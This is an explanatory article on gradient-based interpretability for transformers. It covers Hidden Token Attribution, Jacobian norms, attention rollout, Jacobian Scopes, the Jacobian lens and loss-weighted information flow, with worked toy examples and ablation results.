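# Measuring with gradients how much each input token contributes to a transformer's hidden states

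## Hidden states, token mixing and the gradient measure

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token, which it updates at every layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models have followed it since. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. At first, each vector represents only its own token. Each layer then adds information from other positions, a process called token mixing, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" also depends on "river" and on much of the rest of the sentence.

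One way to measure the mixing is to calculate how strongly a hidden state changes in response to a small change in each input token, then scale the results so they add up to one. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does this for the language model BERT and calls the method Hidden Token Attribution (HTA).

### From tokens to hidden states

BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), so it splits rarer words into several tokens. In one of Brunner and colleagues' test sentences, "foodservice" becomes four tokens. BERT also puts a special classification token in front of every input and a separator token between sentences. These two tokens don't correspond to any word, but they have hidden states like any other token, and each has its own share of the measured contribution.

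For each token, BERT adds three learned vectors: one for the vocabulary entry, one for the position in the sequence, and one for the segment (first or second sentence of a pair). The sum is the input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two published versions, the input embedding has 768 numbers, as does every hidden state in the 12 layers above it. Because the three vectors are added, the derivative of a hidden state with respect to the sum is also its derivative with respect to each vector, so the size of that derivative cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

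Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update position *j*, it takes the dot product of the query at *j* with the key at each position and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax then turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights. The output at *j* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. BERT-Base performs this computation in 12 parallel attention heads per layer and combines their outputs with a linear map.

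The feed-forward block applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately. It can amplify or suppress information that attention has already brought in from other tokens, but it can't bring in any itself.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the old contents of a position carry over into the new vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the original design, normalisation comes after each block. Later models put it before each block, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports. Some, such as Llama 2, also skip subtracting the mean.

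Models also differ in which positions attention can reach. In BERT, every position can attend to every other, so a hidden state can depend on the whole input after one layer. In GPT and the text generators that came after it, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. These models set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. At any depth, the third hidden state therefore depends only on the first three tokens, and the first hidden state never mixes in other tokens.

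### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention weights link input tokens to each other only in the first layer. In later layers, they link positions whose vectors already combine information from several tokens. This limits their use as a measure of mixing, though they seem an obvious choice because the model already computes them, they sum to one, and there is one for every pair of positions.

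Suppose a toy two-layer network that only averages vectors processes the sentence "old dogs sleep". In the first layer, the new vector for "dogs" is 0.6 "old" plus 0.4 "dogs", and the other two vectors stay the same. In the second layer, the position of "sleep" gives weight 0.9 to the position of "dogs", 0.1 to itself and zero to the position of "old". Its new vector is therefore 0.54 "old", 0.36 "dogs" and 0.10 "sleep". "Old" contributes the most to this vector even though its attention weight in the second layer is zero.

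By layer 8 of a real model, the vectors have already been through seven rounds of mixing, with 12 heads in each round. Brunner and colleagues list many earlier papers that read attention between hidden states as attention between words, and they object that these hidden states are mixtures of several words. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) distinguishes between local and global patterns. An attention weight in layer 8 correctly describes what a head does with the vectors that reach it, but it doesn't show which input tokens contributed to those vectors.

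*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) provides some direct evidence of the problem. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown word" marker, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared the ranking with the attention weights at the classification position. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, and slightly negative in the third and fourth. The correlations varied widely between sentences. The replacement scores also measure effects on the model's prediction, not its hidden states, so some of the gap may come from information that reached the classification position but didn't affect the answer. Still, such a steep drop after one layer is what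 one would expect if the weights no longer correspond to individual words once mixing has begun.

Brunner and colleagues prove that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights when the sequence has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT-Base). For a text of 100 tokens, the weights can shift in at least 35 independent directions without changing the output, while staying positive and summing to one.

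One fix is to multiply the attention weights through the layers, as in the "old dogs sleep" arithmetic. Abnar and Zuidema call this attention rollout, and they average each attention matrix equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. Pascual and colleagues point out that tracking attention this way omits the feed-forward blocks. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the words, so changing "old" may change where the model attends. Differentiation accounts for both the feed-forward blocks and the way the weights depend on the words.

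### Derivatives, Jacobian blocks and norms

A derivative measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. For *h* = *a*², the derivative at *a* = 1.5 is 3. If *a* rises by 0.1, the predicted rise in *h* is 0.3, close to the true rise of 0.31. If *a* rises by 1, the predicted rise is 3, but the true rise is 4. This linear approximation gets worse as the change in *a* gets larger.

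Input embeddings and hidden states have many numbers each, so one derivative isn't enough. Suppose they have two. Token 1 enters as (*a*, *b*) and token 2 as (*c*, *d*), and the network computes a hidden state with the coordinates

$$h_1 = a^2 + 6c, \qquad h_2 = 4b + 8c.$$

Each token now has four derivatives, one for each pairing of a hidden coordinate with an input coordinate. Arranged with a row for each hidden coordinate, they form that token's Jacobian block. At *a* = 1.5 the two blocks are

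$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In BERT-Base, each block has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries, and there is one block for every combination of input token, hidden state and layer.

A matrix norm measures the size of each block as a single number, so that tokens can be compared. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 5 for token 1 and 10 for token 2. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For token 1 it is 4, because a small change in *b* produces a change four times as large in the hidden state, and no other change of the same size has a larger effect. For token 2 it is 10, because a change in *c* moves the hidden state along (6, 8), which has length 10.

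### The measure

The relative contribution of token *i* to the hidden state at position *j* after layer *l* is the norm of its Jacobian block divided by the sum of the norms for all input tokens. With $x_i$ for the input embedding of token *i* and $h_j^l$ for the hidden state,

$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert J_{i,j}^{l} \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert J_{k,j}^{l} \rVert}, \qquad J_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\partial h_j^{l}}{\partial x_i}.$$

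This formula defines Hidden Token Attribution. Every value lies between 0 and 1, and the values for a given hidden state add up to 1. The choice of norm affects the shares somewhat. In the two-number example, token 1's share is 5/15, or 33%, under the Frobenius norm and 4/14, or 29%, under the spectral norm. The shares also depend on the input. At *a* = 0, the entry 3 in the first block becomes 0, and token 1's share under the Frobenius norm falls to 29%.

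Brunner and colleagues justify the formula with the first-order Taylor expansion, the general form of the linear approximation above. Near the actual input, the change in a hidden state is roughly the Jacobian times the change in the embeddings, so the hidden state is sensitive to a token whose block of the Jacobian is large. They use a norm, which has no sign, because they want to measure how much each token contributes to the hidden state. To determine whether a word counts for or against a model's decision, they consider the dot product of the embedding with the gradient the natural choice.

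The formula accounts for mixing through the chain rule, the rule for differentiating a function of a function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) expands the Jacobian block into a sum over every route by which a token's influence can pass between positions through the layers, with the derivatives along each route multiplied together. In "old dogs sleep", the only route from "old" to the final vector of "sleep" goes through "dogs", and it contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The toy network's gradient shares are therefore 54%, 36% and 10%, exactly the proportions of the mixture.

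That exact agreement depends on the toy network being linear. In a real transformer, the routes also pass through softmaxes, feed-forward blocks and normalisations, and the derivative gives only the sensitivity at one point. Pascual and colleagues describe HTA as measuring how much information from each token a hidden state contains. That is a stronger claim than the formula alone justifies, because a hidden state can encode a word and still barely change when that word's embedding changes slightly.

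### Where the measure came from

Differentiating a network with respect to its input is older than the transformer. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed class saliency maps for image classifiers. They differentiated the score for one class with respect to every pixel and used the absolute value of the derivative as that pixel's importance. For colour images, they took the largest absolute value across the colour channels. They justified using the derivative with the Taylor expansion, and noted that others had already used a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. However, they explained only a single output score and didn't convert the pixel importances into shares.

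Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a question closer to token mixing. A unit deep in an image network can in principle depend on a large patch of the image, called its receptive field. Luo and colleagues differentiated one central unit with respect to each input pixel to find which pixels have a non-negligible effect on it. For stacks of simple convolutional layers, they showed that the effect falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows linearly, so a deeper unit effectively uses a smaller fraction of its field. The reason to measure mixing in BERT is similar, since every hidden state can depend on every token but may depend on some only slightly. Luo and colleagues used derivatives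 of one number with respect to another and did not normalise them.

Work on graph networks, which update each node of a graph from its neighbours, also divides by the total. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, define the influence of node *y* on node *x* as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian of *x*'s last-layer vector with respect to *y*'s input features. They divide this by the sum over all nodes and call the result an influence distribution. (Their displayed formula leaves out the absolute values. If the 4 in the block of token 1 above were −4, the definition in words would give that token a score of 7, and the formula would give −1.) They also prove that, under a simplifying assumption about the network's nonlinear units, the influence distribution of a common type of graph network matches, on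 average, the distribution of where a random walk from *x* ends after as many steps as there are layers. In densely connected parts of a graph, the walk could soon be almost anywhere, so every node's vector then draws about equally on all the others.

Xu and colleagues' definition becomes the formula for HTA if tokens replace nodes and a matrix norm replaces the sum of absolute values. Their work therefore anticipates HTA, as does that of Luo and colleagues, though more loosely. This similarity doesn't show that Brunner and colleagues drew on either paper. They cite Simonyan and colleagues for gradient attribution and mention neither of the other two. In their 2020 ICLR paper, Brunner and colleagues added the application to a transformer's hidden states at every layer, where they found heavy mixing.

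Others have since adapted the measure. Pascual and colleagues note that it works between any two vectors that the computation connects, and apply it to the outputs of single attention heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* uses the norm of the block without the division, and calls it a natural measure of mixing in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) starts from the last hidden state of models that generate text. Building the full Jacobian would take one backward pass through the network for each number in the hidden state, so the paper multiplies the Jacobian by a single chosen vector, which takes one pass for all the input tokens together.

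## Choosing what to explain: a hidden state or the model's decision

Multiplying the Jacobian by a chosen vector, as *Jacobian Scopes* does, saves computation but changes what the scores mean. A full Jacobian block describes how a token affects every coordinate of a hidden state, while the product describes only the effect on one combination of those coordinates. If that combination is the model's score for a possible next word, the product explains part of a decision rather than the hidden state as a whole. Papers use similar gradients and terms ("contribution", "influence", "information flow") for both measures, so a researcher can easily compute one and report it as the other.

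### The two aims side by side

Tracing input into a hidden state means picking a layer and a position and finding which input tokens the vector there depends on. Explaining a decision, called output explanation, instead scores input tokens by their effect on a single number, such as a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" or the logit of one next token. A logit is the raw score of a class or token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

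An explanation of the model's output can give each token's contribution a sign, because the output score is a single number that can only go up or down. In a film review, for example, the word "dull" presumably lowers the score for "positive". A hidden state is a vector, and a change that raises its 12th coordinate and lowers its 500th has no overall sign, so the natural way to measure the change is with a norm, which ignores signs.

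For a scalar output *s*, the usual signed score is gradient times input, the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient of the output:

$$g_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}.$$

Under the linear approximation, shrinking the embedding of token *i* to zero changes *s* by −*g*ᵢ, so a positive score *g*ᵢ means that the token supports the output. This prediction can be badly wrong for a real network because shrinking an embedding to zero is a large change.

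| | Tracing input into a hidden state | Explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A vector (768 numbers in BERT-Base) | One number, such as a class score or logit |
| Sign | None | Positive or negative |
| Dependence on a task or class | None in the formula | A different class or token gives different scores |
| Natural score | Norm of the Jacobian block, divided by the total | Gradient times input |
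| Test of success | Change an embedding and see whether the hidden state moves as predicted | Remove a token and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| Conclusion allowed | "This hidden state is more sensitive to token A than to token C" | "Token C lowered this logit", to the accuracy of the linear approximation |

In an appendix, Brunner and colleagues point out that HTA is task-independent because it uses hidden states and never the model's output. Attention weights are also task-independent, so the two can be compared directly. Task-independence also let them use the published pretrained BERT, which has hidden states but no sentiment score to explain, without fine-tuning it (training it further on one task). Using that model made their results comparable with earlier work on BERT's attention.

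Although the formula is independent of any task, the model's weights come from training on particular tasks, and the hidden states reflect that. Brunner and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the classification token draws most of its context from around the boundary between two sentences because BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another. They also fine-tuned BERT on paraphrase detection and on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning made it markedly harder to match each vector leaving the last layer with the vector that had entered it at the same position when they compared vectors by ordinary distance, but made much less difference when they compared only the angles between vectors. Shares from the pretrained model therefore may not hold for a fine-tuned one, and anyone interested in the fine-tuned model should compute them on that model.

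### Three tokens, two rankings

A small linear network shows how far the two aims can diverge. Its hidden state has two coordinates and is the sum of Jacobian block times input embedding for three tokens, A, B and C:

$$h = J_A x_A + J_B x_B + J_C x_C,$$

$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

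with the inputs $x_A = (1, 1)$, $x_B = (1, 0.4)$ and $x_C = (2, 0)$. Token A adds (3, 0) to the hidden state, B adds (2.5, 1) and C adds (2, −2), for a total of (7.5, −1). The model's decision depends on one logit, which equals the second coordinate and so has the value −1.

| Token | Frobenius norm of the block | Share of the hidden state | Gradient of the logit | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
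| A | 3.00 | 37.7% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 3.54 | 44.5% | (0, 2.5) | +1 |
| C | 1.41 | 17.8% | (−1, 0) | −2 |

Token C contributes least to the hidden state but most to the decision. Token A accounts for more than a third of the total contribution to the hidden state, yet it has no effect on the decision. Under the spectral norm, A and B swap ranks for the hidden state, but C still comes last.

Removing tokens confirms the gradient times input scores, because the linear approximation is exact in a linear network. The logit rises from −1 to +1 without C, falls from −1 to −2 without B, and stays at −1 without A, even though removing A moves the hidden state from (7.5, −1) to (4.5, −1).

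The two rankings differ because both the target and the score have changed. If we change only the target and keep the norm as the score, the logit's gradients have lengths 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 1 for C, so A gets no share but B still ranks above C. C ranks above B only when we multiply the gradient by the input, because C's input is 2 in the coordinate that affects the logit and B's is 0.4. HTA doesn't multiply by the input, so the size of an embedding has no direct effect on the shares.

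If we add a second logit equal to the first coordinate, its gradient times input is +3 for A, +2.5 for B and +2 for C, so A ranks first and C last. The hidden state and its shares don't change, so no single ranking of the tokens for the hidden state could match the rankings for both logits.

A token can therefore contribute to a hidden state without affecting the decision being explained. Later layers may use little of what the token added, or use it at another position for a different prediction. So a word can have a high share without the model relying on it, or a low share and still be important. A token with a score of zero for a decision may also have contributed to the hidden state.

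### Jacobian Scopes: part of the final hidden state

Several methods fall between the two aims. *Jacobian Scopes* differentiates a hidden state, but it uses the last one, from which the model computes its next-token prediction, and keeps only the part of the derivative relevant to some feature of that prediction.

Let *y* be the final hidden state at the last position, after the final normalisation. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits. With $J_t$ for the Jacobian block of *y* with respect to the embedding of token *t*, and *v* for the chosen vector, the score is

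$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert.$$

When *v* has length one, this is the furthest that a small change in the embedding can move *y* along *v*, per unit of change. The row vector inside the norm is a vector–Jacobian product. To compute it, one treats *v* as constant, computes the single number *v* · *y* and runs one backward pass. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

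The squared Frobenius norm of the block is the sum of the squared scores along any full set of perpendicular directions of length one. For token B above, the score is 2.5 along each of the two coordinates, so the Frobenius norm is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. HTA with the Frobenius norm counts all these directions equally, while each of the three Scopes uses only one.

**Semantic Scope** uses the row of *W* that belongs to a target word:

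$$\lVert w_{\text{target}}^{\top} J_t \rVert.$$

Since $w_{\text{target}} \cdot y$ is the word's logit, the score is the length of that logit's gradient. It is an ordinary, unsigned explanation of the model's output, close to what Simonyan and colleagues computed for images. In a test sentence for the language model LLaMA-3.2 1B, the score linked the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". In the three-token example, the scores are 0, 2.5 and 1.

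**Fisher Scope** covers the whole predicted distribution, which is useful when many next words would do, as in translation. Its score is

$$\lVert u_1^{\top} J_t \rVert, \qquad F = W^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) W,$$

where *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities and $u_1$ is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix *F*. This is the direction in which a small move of *y* changes the probabilities most. The paper measures the change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An ordinary gradient would be useless here. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its gradient at that point is zero for every token. The first term that survives is quadratic, and its average over random small changes to token *t* is proportional to

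$$\sum_i \lambda_i \lVert u_i^{\top} J_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of direction $u_i$. Fisher Scope keeps only the first direction. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, that direction accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, on average over 1,000 passages, and the top ten for about 65%. Using up to 256 directions improved the results of the ablation test below only slightly, at the cost of one more backward pass for each direction.

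**Temperature Scope** uses the direction of the hidden state itself, $\hat{y} = y / \lVert y \rVert$:

$$\lVert \hat{y}^{\top} J_t \rVert.$$

This score is the length of the gradient of $\lVert y \rVert$. If *y* gets longer without changing direction, all the logits grow by the same factor and the prediction becomes more confident. The score is meant mainly for sequences of numbers, where the predicted probabilities often form a bell curve that narrows as *y* gets longer. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a series from a chaotic system, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one.

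For ordinary text, *Jacobian Scopes* shows that ranking tokens by their effect on the length of *y* is equivalent to ranking them by their effect on the entropy of the prediction (how spread out it is), provided the direction of *y* stays fixed. A change to a real token usually alters the direction as well. If the model in the three-token example has a vocabulary of two words, one with the logit above and the other with a logit of zero, Temperature Scope scores A at 2.97, B at 2.50 and C at 1.12. Token A ranks first, but changing it can't affect either probability, because the change both lengthens and turns the hidden state, and the two effects on the logit cancel. Fisher Scope correctly gives A zero. The entropy argument therefore only partly explains Temperature Scope's good empirical results on text, which are reported below.

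### How the Scopes did under ablation

*Jacobian Scopes* tests the scores by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input and measuring what changes. The experiment used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage, and IWSLT2017, a set of German texts with English translations. For each method, the experiment replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word, and combined the three results into one number, where more negative is better.

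The baselines were a random choice of tokens, a version of gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at 20 points between an all-zero input and the real one. The paper's "Input × Gradient" multiplies the embedding and the gradient coordinate by coordinate and takes the length of the result. Unlike the signed dot product defined above, it has no sign, and positive and negative coordinates can't cancel.

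| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Input × Gradient | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
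| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
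| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

In ten of the twelve rows, the best Scope beat the best baseline by a statistically significant margin. The row for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive, and integrated gradients clearly won the remaining row. The winning margins are small, between 0.03 and 0.16, while the gap between random choice and the best method is about 0.6 to 1.5. The comparison also favours the Scopes a little, because it picks the best of three Scopes but the best of only two gradient baselines, using the same averages that it then tests.

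Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use the correct word, yet they usually did at least as well as the methods that do. The paper's explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Semantic Scope, which does use the correct word, beat Input × Gradient in only six of the twelve rows, so multiplying by the input didn't consistently help or hurt here.

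Some of the results depend on what replaces a token. When the experiment replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all twelve rows, including the one where integrated gradients had scored best. But with the padding token, all five gradient methods scored almost the same for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA (−0.80 or −0.81, against −0.63 for random choice).

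All of this evidence concerns output explanation. The experiment measured the probability of a word, so it shows that the scores identify tokens that matter to the prediction. It didn't measure how far the hidden state moved, so a good result can't validate HTA's shares for a hidden state in the middle of the network.

### The Jacobian lens: from a hidden state to the output

The Jacobian lens differentiates the part of the network above a hidden state, rather than the part below it as HTA does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the lens to find out which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Anthropic announced the work on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

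For each layer *l*, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the final-layer hidden states with respect to the hidden state at layer *l*, then average the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards:

$$\bar{J}_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar{J}_l h_l)\right).$$

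The average matrix stands in for all the layers above *l*. The model's usual final steps then produce a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the top few words describe the hidden state. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

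An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the hidden state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues find that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree in the last several layers, and that the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

Apart from the normalisation, a word's score in the lens is gradient times input applied to the hidden state, that is, the dot product of the hidden state with an averaged gradient of the word's logit. Unlike an HTA share, this score can be negative. But it does not show which input tokens produced the hidden state. In the three-token example, where no layers remain above the hidden state, the lens would give the logit's value of −1 without distinguishing A, B and C.

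An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives evidence from a real model that a hidden state can contain information the model doesn't use. For each of many concepts, they took the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a weighted sum of 16 of the lens's word directions, with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The weighted sum typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

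The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped all or part of the chosen item's vector for that of another item. They scaled the partial swaps to the same size. Swapping only the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%. Nearly all of the variance that distinguished a concept in the hidden state therefore had little effect on the model's answer.

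That remainder may still have other uses. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model either to predict the next word of a passage or to name a property of the passage, such as its tense. The word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about tense, but the model's next-word predictions were in the right tense even without it. The lens picks out material that the model can put into words, but the model uses other material too.

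### What averaging removes

Because the lens averages over contexts, it can also hide effects whose sign varies between them. Suppose a change along one direction of the hidden state raises a word's logit by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the rest, so its average effect is zero. Another direction that always raises the logit by 1 has an average effect of 1 and looks more important, although its effect is weaker in every context.

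Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a general result. For a direction *v* of length one, the length of $\bar{J}_l v$ is the product

$$\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Here *a* is the average size of the effect on later hidden states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is higher when the effect points the same way at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ is higher when it points the same way in different contexts. (Ostrow and colleagues start averaging at the next position, while Gurnee and colleagues include the current one.) The topic of a document, which stays roughly constant from word to word, would have a higher $\rho_\tau$ than a word's part of speech. None of the factors measures how much the hidden states vary along *v*, so a direction that the lens favours can explain almost any fraction of their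 variance. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens's directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

The formula follows from the definition of the average, so it holds for any model, but Ostrow and colleagues tested which directions score well only in two-layer transformers. They trained these to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, and varied how persistent, how steady over time, or how consistent across contexts the variables were. The lens ranked the variables largely as the theory predicted. For example, when the variables moved around a ring at different speeds, the order was right in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The match was weaker for consistency across contexts, where the least consistent variable had a much higher $\rho_c$ in the transformer than the theory predicted. Ostrow and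 colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models, so we don't yet know how strongly each factor shapes the lens in a model like Claude.

HTA avoids this kind of cancellation because it takes the norm of each block before any averaging over sentences. An effect of +5 in one sentence and −5 in another counts as 5 both times. This makes HTA suitable for measuring how much a token mixes into a hidden state, but it can't show whether the token's effect is consistent across sentences. The lens can show consistency, but it can miss effects that cancel in the average.

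### "Information flow" weighted by the loss

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses language that sounds much closer to token mixing. Wang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain two film reviews, each followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative", and then a third review for the model to label. They wanted to know how information travels from the example reviews through the label words to the final position, where the model predicts the third review's label.

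For layer *l*, they calculate

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|,$$

where $A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights in head *h*, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. They call the entry in row *i* and column *j* the significance of the information flow from word *j* to word *i*. It has the same form as gradient times input, with an attention weight as the input and the loss as the output. By the linear approximation, each head's term estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. (The absolute value comes after the sum over heads, so heads can cancel each other, but Wang and colleagues report similar results when they take it first.)

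A large flow of information that doesn't affect the answer gets a score near zero, just as token A did for the logit. The score also depends on which answer is correct. In the three-token example with a two-word vocabulary, the first word has a probability of 27%. The derivative of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to that word's logit is −0.73 if the word is the right answer and +0.27 if the other word is. In the second case, every token's effect on the loss is smaller by a factor of 2.7, although the hidden state and the prediction are the same. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the derivative is close to zero, however much mixing occurs.

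Wang and colleagues applied the score to the 48-layer GPT2-XL on four text classification datasets, using 1,000 test examples from each. In the early layers, the score was high for links from the example texts to the label words and low for links from the label words to the final position. In the deep layers, links from the label words to the final position dominated. They concluded that information from the examples gathers at the label words in the early layers, and that the model later uses it to produce its answer.

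They then set the attention from each label word to all earlier words to zero in some layers, so that no information from the example text could reach the label word there. This changed the model's answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Cutting off random other words also had little effect. Results for the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, supported the same account. In the deep layers of both models, the attention from the final position to each label word also predicted the model's answer fairly well, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

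The blocking experiment is good evidence that the early links into the label words matter to the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much of a label word's hidden state comes from the review before it. To measure that, one would compute HTA's shares for the label word's hidden state after, say, layer 10, and add up the shares of the review's tokens. The total could be large even if the review made no difference to the model's answer.

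## Computing the derivatives and reducing them to one score per token

Anyone computing the shares for a label word, or for any other hidden state, first has to choose a source and a target. The source is a set of vectors, one per token, whose influence the scores should measure. The target is the vector they influence. These two choices fix the Jacobian blocks, but reducing each block to a single number takes a further choice, and that choice can change which token comes first. For the three-token network of the previous section, the options discussed below give these shares:

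| What the score measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the block | 37.7% | 44.5% | 17.8% |
| Spectral norm of the block | 43.4% | 36.2% | 20.5% |
| Frobenius norm, after normalising the hidden state | 10.6% | 66.6% | 22.9% |
| Frobenius norm, after tripling the second hidden coordinate | 21.3% | 56.2% | 22.5% |
| Length of the gradient of the summed coordinates | 45.9% | 54.1% | 0% |

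### Source and target

The usual source is the input embeddings, which Brunner and colleagues use. As noted earlier, leaving the position and segment vectors out of the source wouldn't change the blocks. However, Google's BERT code normalises the input embeddings before the first layer, and the scores depend on whether the source is the vectors before or after this step. Using the vectors before normalisation gives relatively larger scores to tokens with small vectors, because normalisation divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation.

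The source can also be the hidden states entering a later layer, which Pascual and colleagues use to study what one attention head does with the vectors it receives. The scores then belong to positions rather than words, since each of those vectors is already a mixture. Scoring the words requires multiplying the full derivative blocks of successive layers, summing the products over all intermediate positions, and only then taking a norm. Multiplying the shares instead would miss any cancellation between routes.

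HTA's target is the output of a whole layer. Pascual and colleagues use the output of a single head, before the linear map that combines the heads. In BERT-Base that output has 64 numbers, so each block has 64 rows instead of 768.

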